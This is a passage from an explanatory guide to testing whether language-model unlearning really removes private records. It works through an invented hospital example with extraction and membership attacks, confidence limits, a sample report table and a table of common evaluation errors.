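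The next step is to run quick probes on every candidate method. The hospital has three methods, and with one answer per patient it extracts 31 notes after method A, four after method B and none after method C. It can reject A immediately. A second run on B extracts the same four patients' notes, so it rejects B too. A stronger attack couldn't reverse either rejection, because an attack's success is a lower bound on how much can be extracted. Quick probes can also rank the remaining methods, though stronger attacks sometimes change the order.

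These results justify only a more demanding test of method C. The evaluator now samples 3,200 answers per patient, using several wordings of the question and at least one attack designed specifically for method C, and runs the same questions on the retrained model. If the hospital also claims that nobody can tell who was in the data, it needs a membership attack with a separate rule for each record. It should also test some patients whose data was retained, since unlearning can expose them.

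The result can be a pass, a fail or undecided. If no answer leaks a note, the upper confidence limit on each patient's chance of a leak over 100 answers is just under 9%, and C passes. If one patient's note appears in 90% of answers, C fails. If one note appears twice in 3,200 answers, the best estimate of the chance over 100 answers is 6%, which is under the allowed limit, but the upper confidence limit is 18%, which is over it. The hospital should then record the result as undecided and collect more answers for that patient.

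### What to report

EMA's form is a good template for the report. It has entries for the reference population, the risk before anonymisation, the target, the remaining risk, the limitations of the approach and a justification for any departure from the guidance. For unlearning, the risk before anonymisation becomes the attack's success on the original model, and the report needs a separate entry for the retrained model.

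Describing the attacker takes only a short paragraph, as in *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025). That paper's attacker has the weights of the original and unlearned models, the training data and the list of removed records, and tries to tell whether a given record was used to train either model. Few people other than an auditor would have all of this, but readers know exactly which attacker the results apply to.

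If none of the 1.28 million answers leaks, the hospital's report on method C might look like this.

| Entry | Method C (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model does not output the diagnosis sentence of a removed note |
| Attacker | Knows the patient's name and date of birth, that the patient was in the data, and the unlearning method |
| Access | Text answers at the hospital's sampling settings; no weights and no earlier model |
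| Query budget | 100 answers per patient |
| Test | 3,200 answers for each of 400 patients; several wordings; one adaptive attack |
| Controls | One answer per patient: 120 notes from the original model, none from the retrained model. Full test: none from the retrained model |
| Mean over 100 answers | No leaks; upper 95% limit about 0.02% |
| Maximum over 100 answers | No leaks; upper 95% limit 8.9% |
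| Verdict | Accepted for use on the hospital's server; not tested for public weights |

The mean and the maximum come from the same answers, yet the limit on the maximum is almost 400 times as high. The mean uses everything the evaluator learns about 400 patients, while the result for Anna uses only her 3,200 answers. A report that gave only the mean would make the test look far more conclusive than it is for any one patient.

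### Common errors and how to spot them

| Error | How it shows in a paper | Effect on apparent forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Treating no successes as no leakage | A score of 0% without the number of attempts or an upper limit | Overstated |
| Testing one greedy answer against a persistent attacker | A temperature of zero, or no sampling settings | Usually overstated |
| Averaging over people | A mean or an AUC, but no maximum and no result at a low false positive rate | Overstated for the most exposed |
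| Attacking only random records | No separate result for unusual or strongly memorised records | Overstated |
| Using a probe that can't succeed | No result for the original model | Overstated |
| Describing one attacker and testing another | An attacker who knows the method but runs a standard attack | Overstated |
| Letting the probe supply the answer | Prompts or further training that use the forgotten records, without a control | Understated |
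| Counting guesses as memory | No result for a retrained model or matched unseen records | Understated |
| Rewarding excess forgetting | The lowest score wins, even if it is below the retrained model's | Overstated |
| Ignoring the people who stay | Attacks on the forget set only | Hides harm to others |

Several of these, such as a missing control, are easy to overlook because the published number is correct. Fu and colleagues attacked a small language model after NPO, sorting records into forgotten, retained and unseen. On one dataset the attack scored 70.6 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed records and wrong labels. The same attack scored 73.7 after retraining, so by this measure NPO leaked no more than retraining did. Without that comparison, 70.6 would look like a serious failure of NPO. Both scores describe whole groups of records, so a hospital would still have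 to look for its own four patients.
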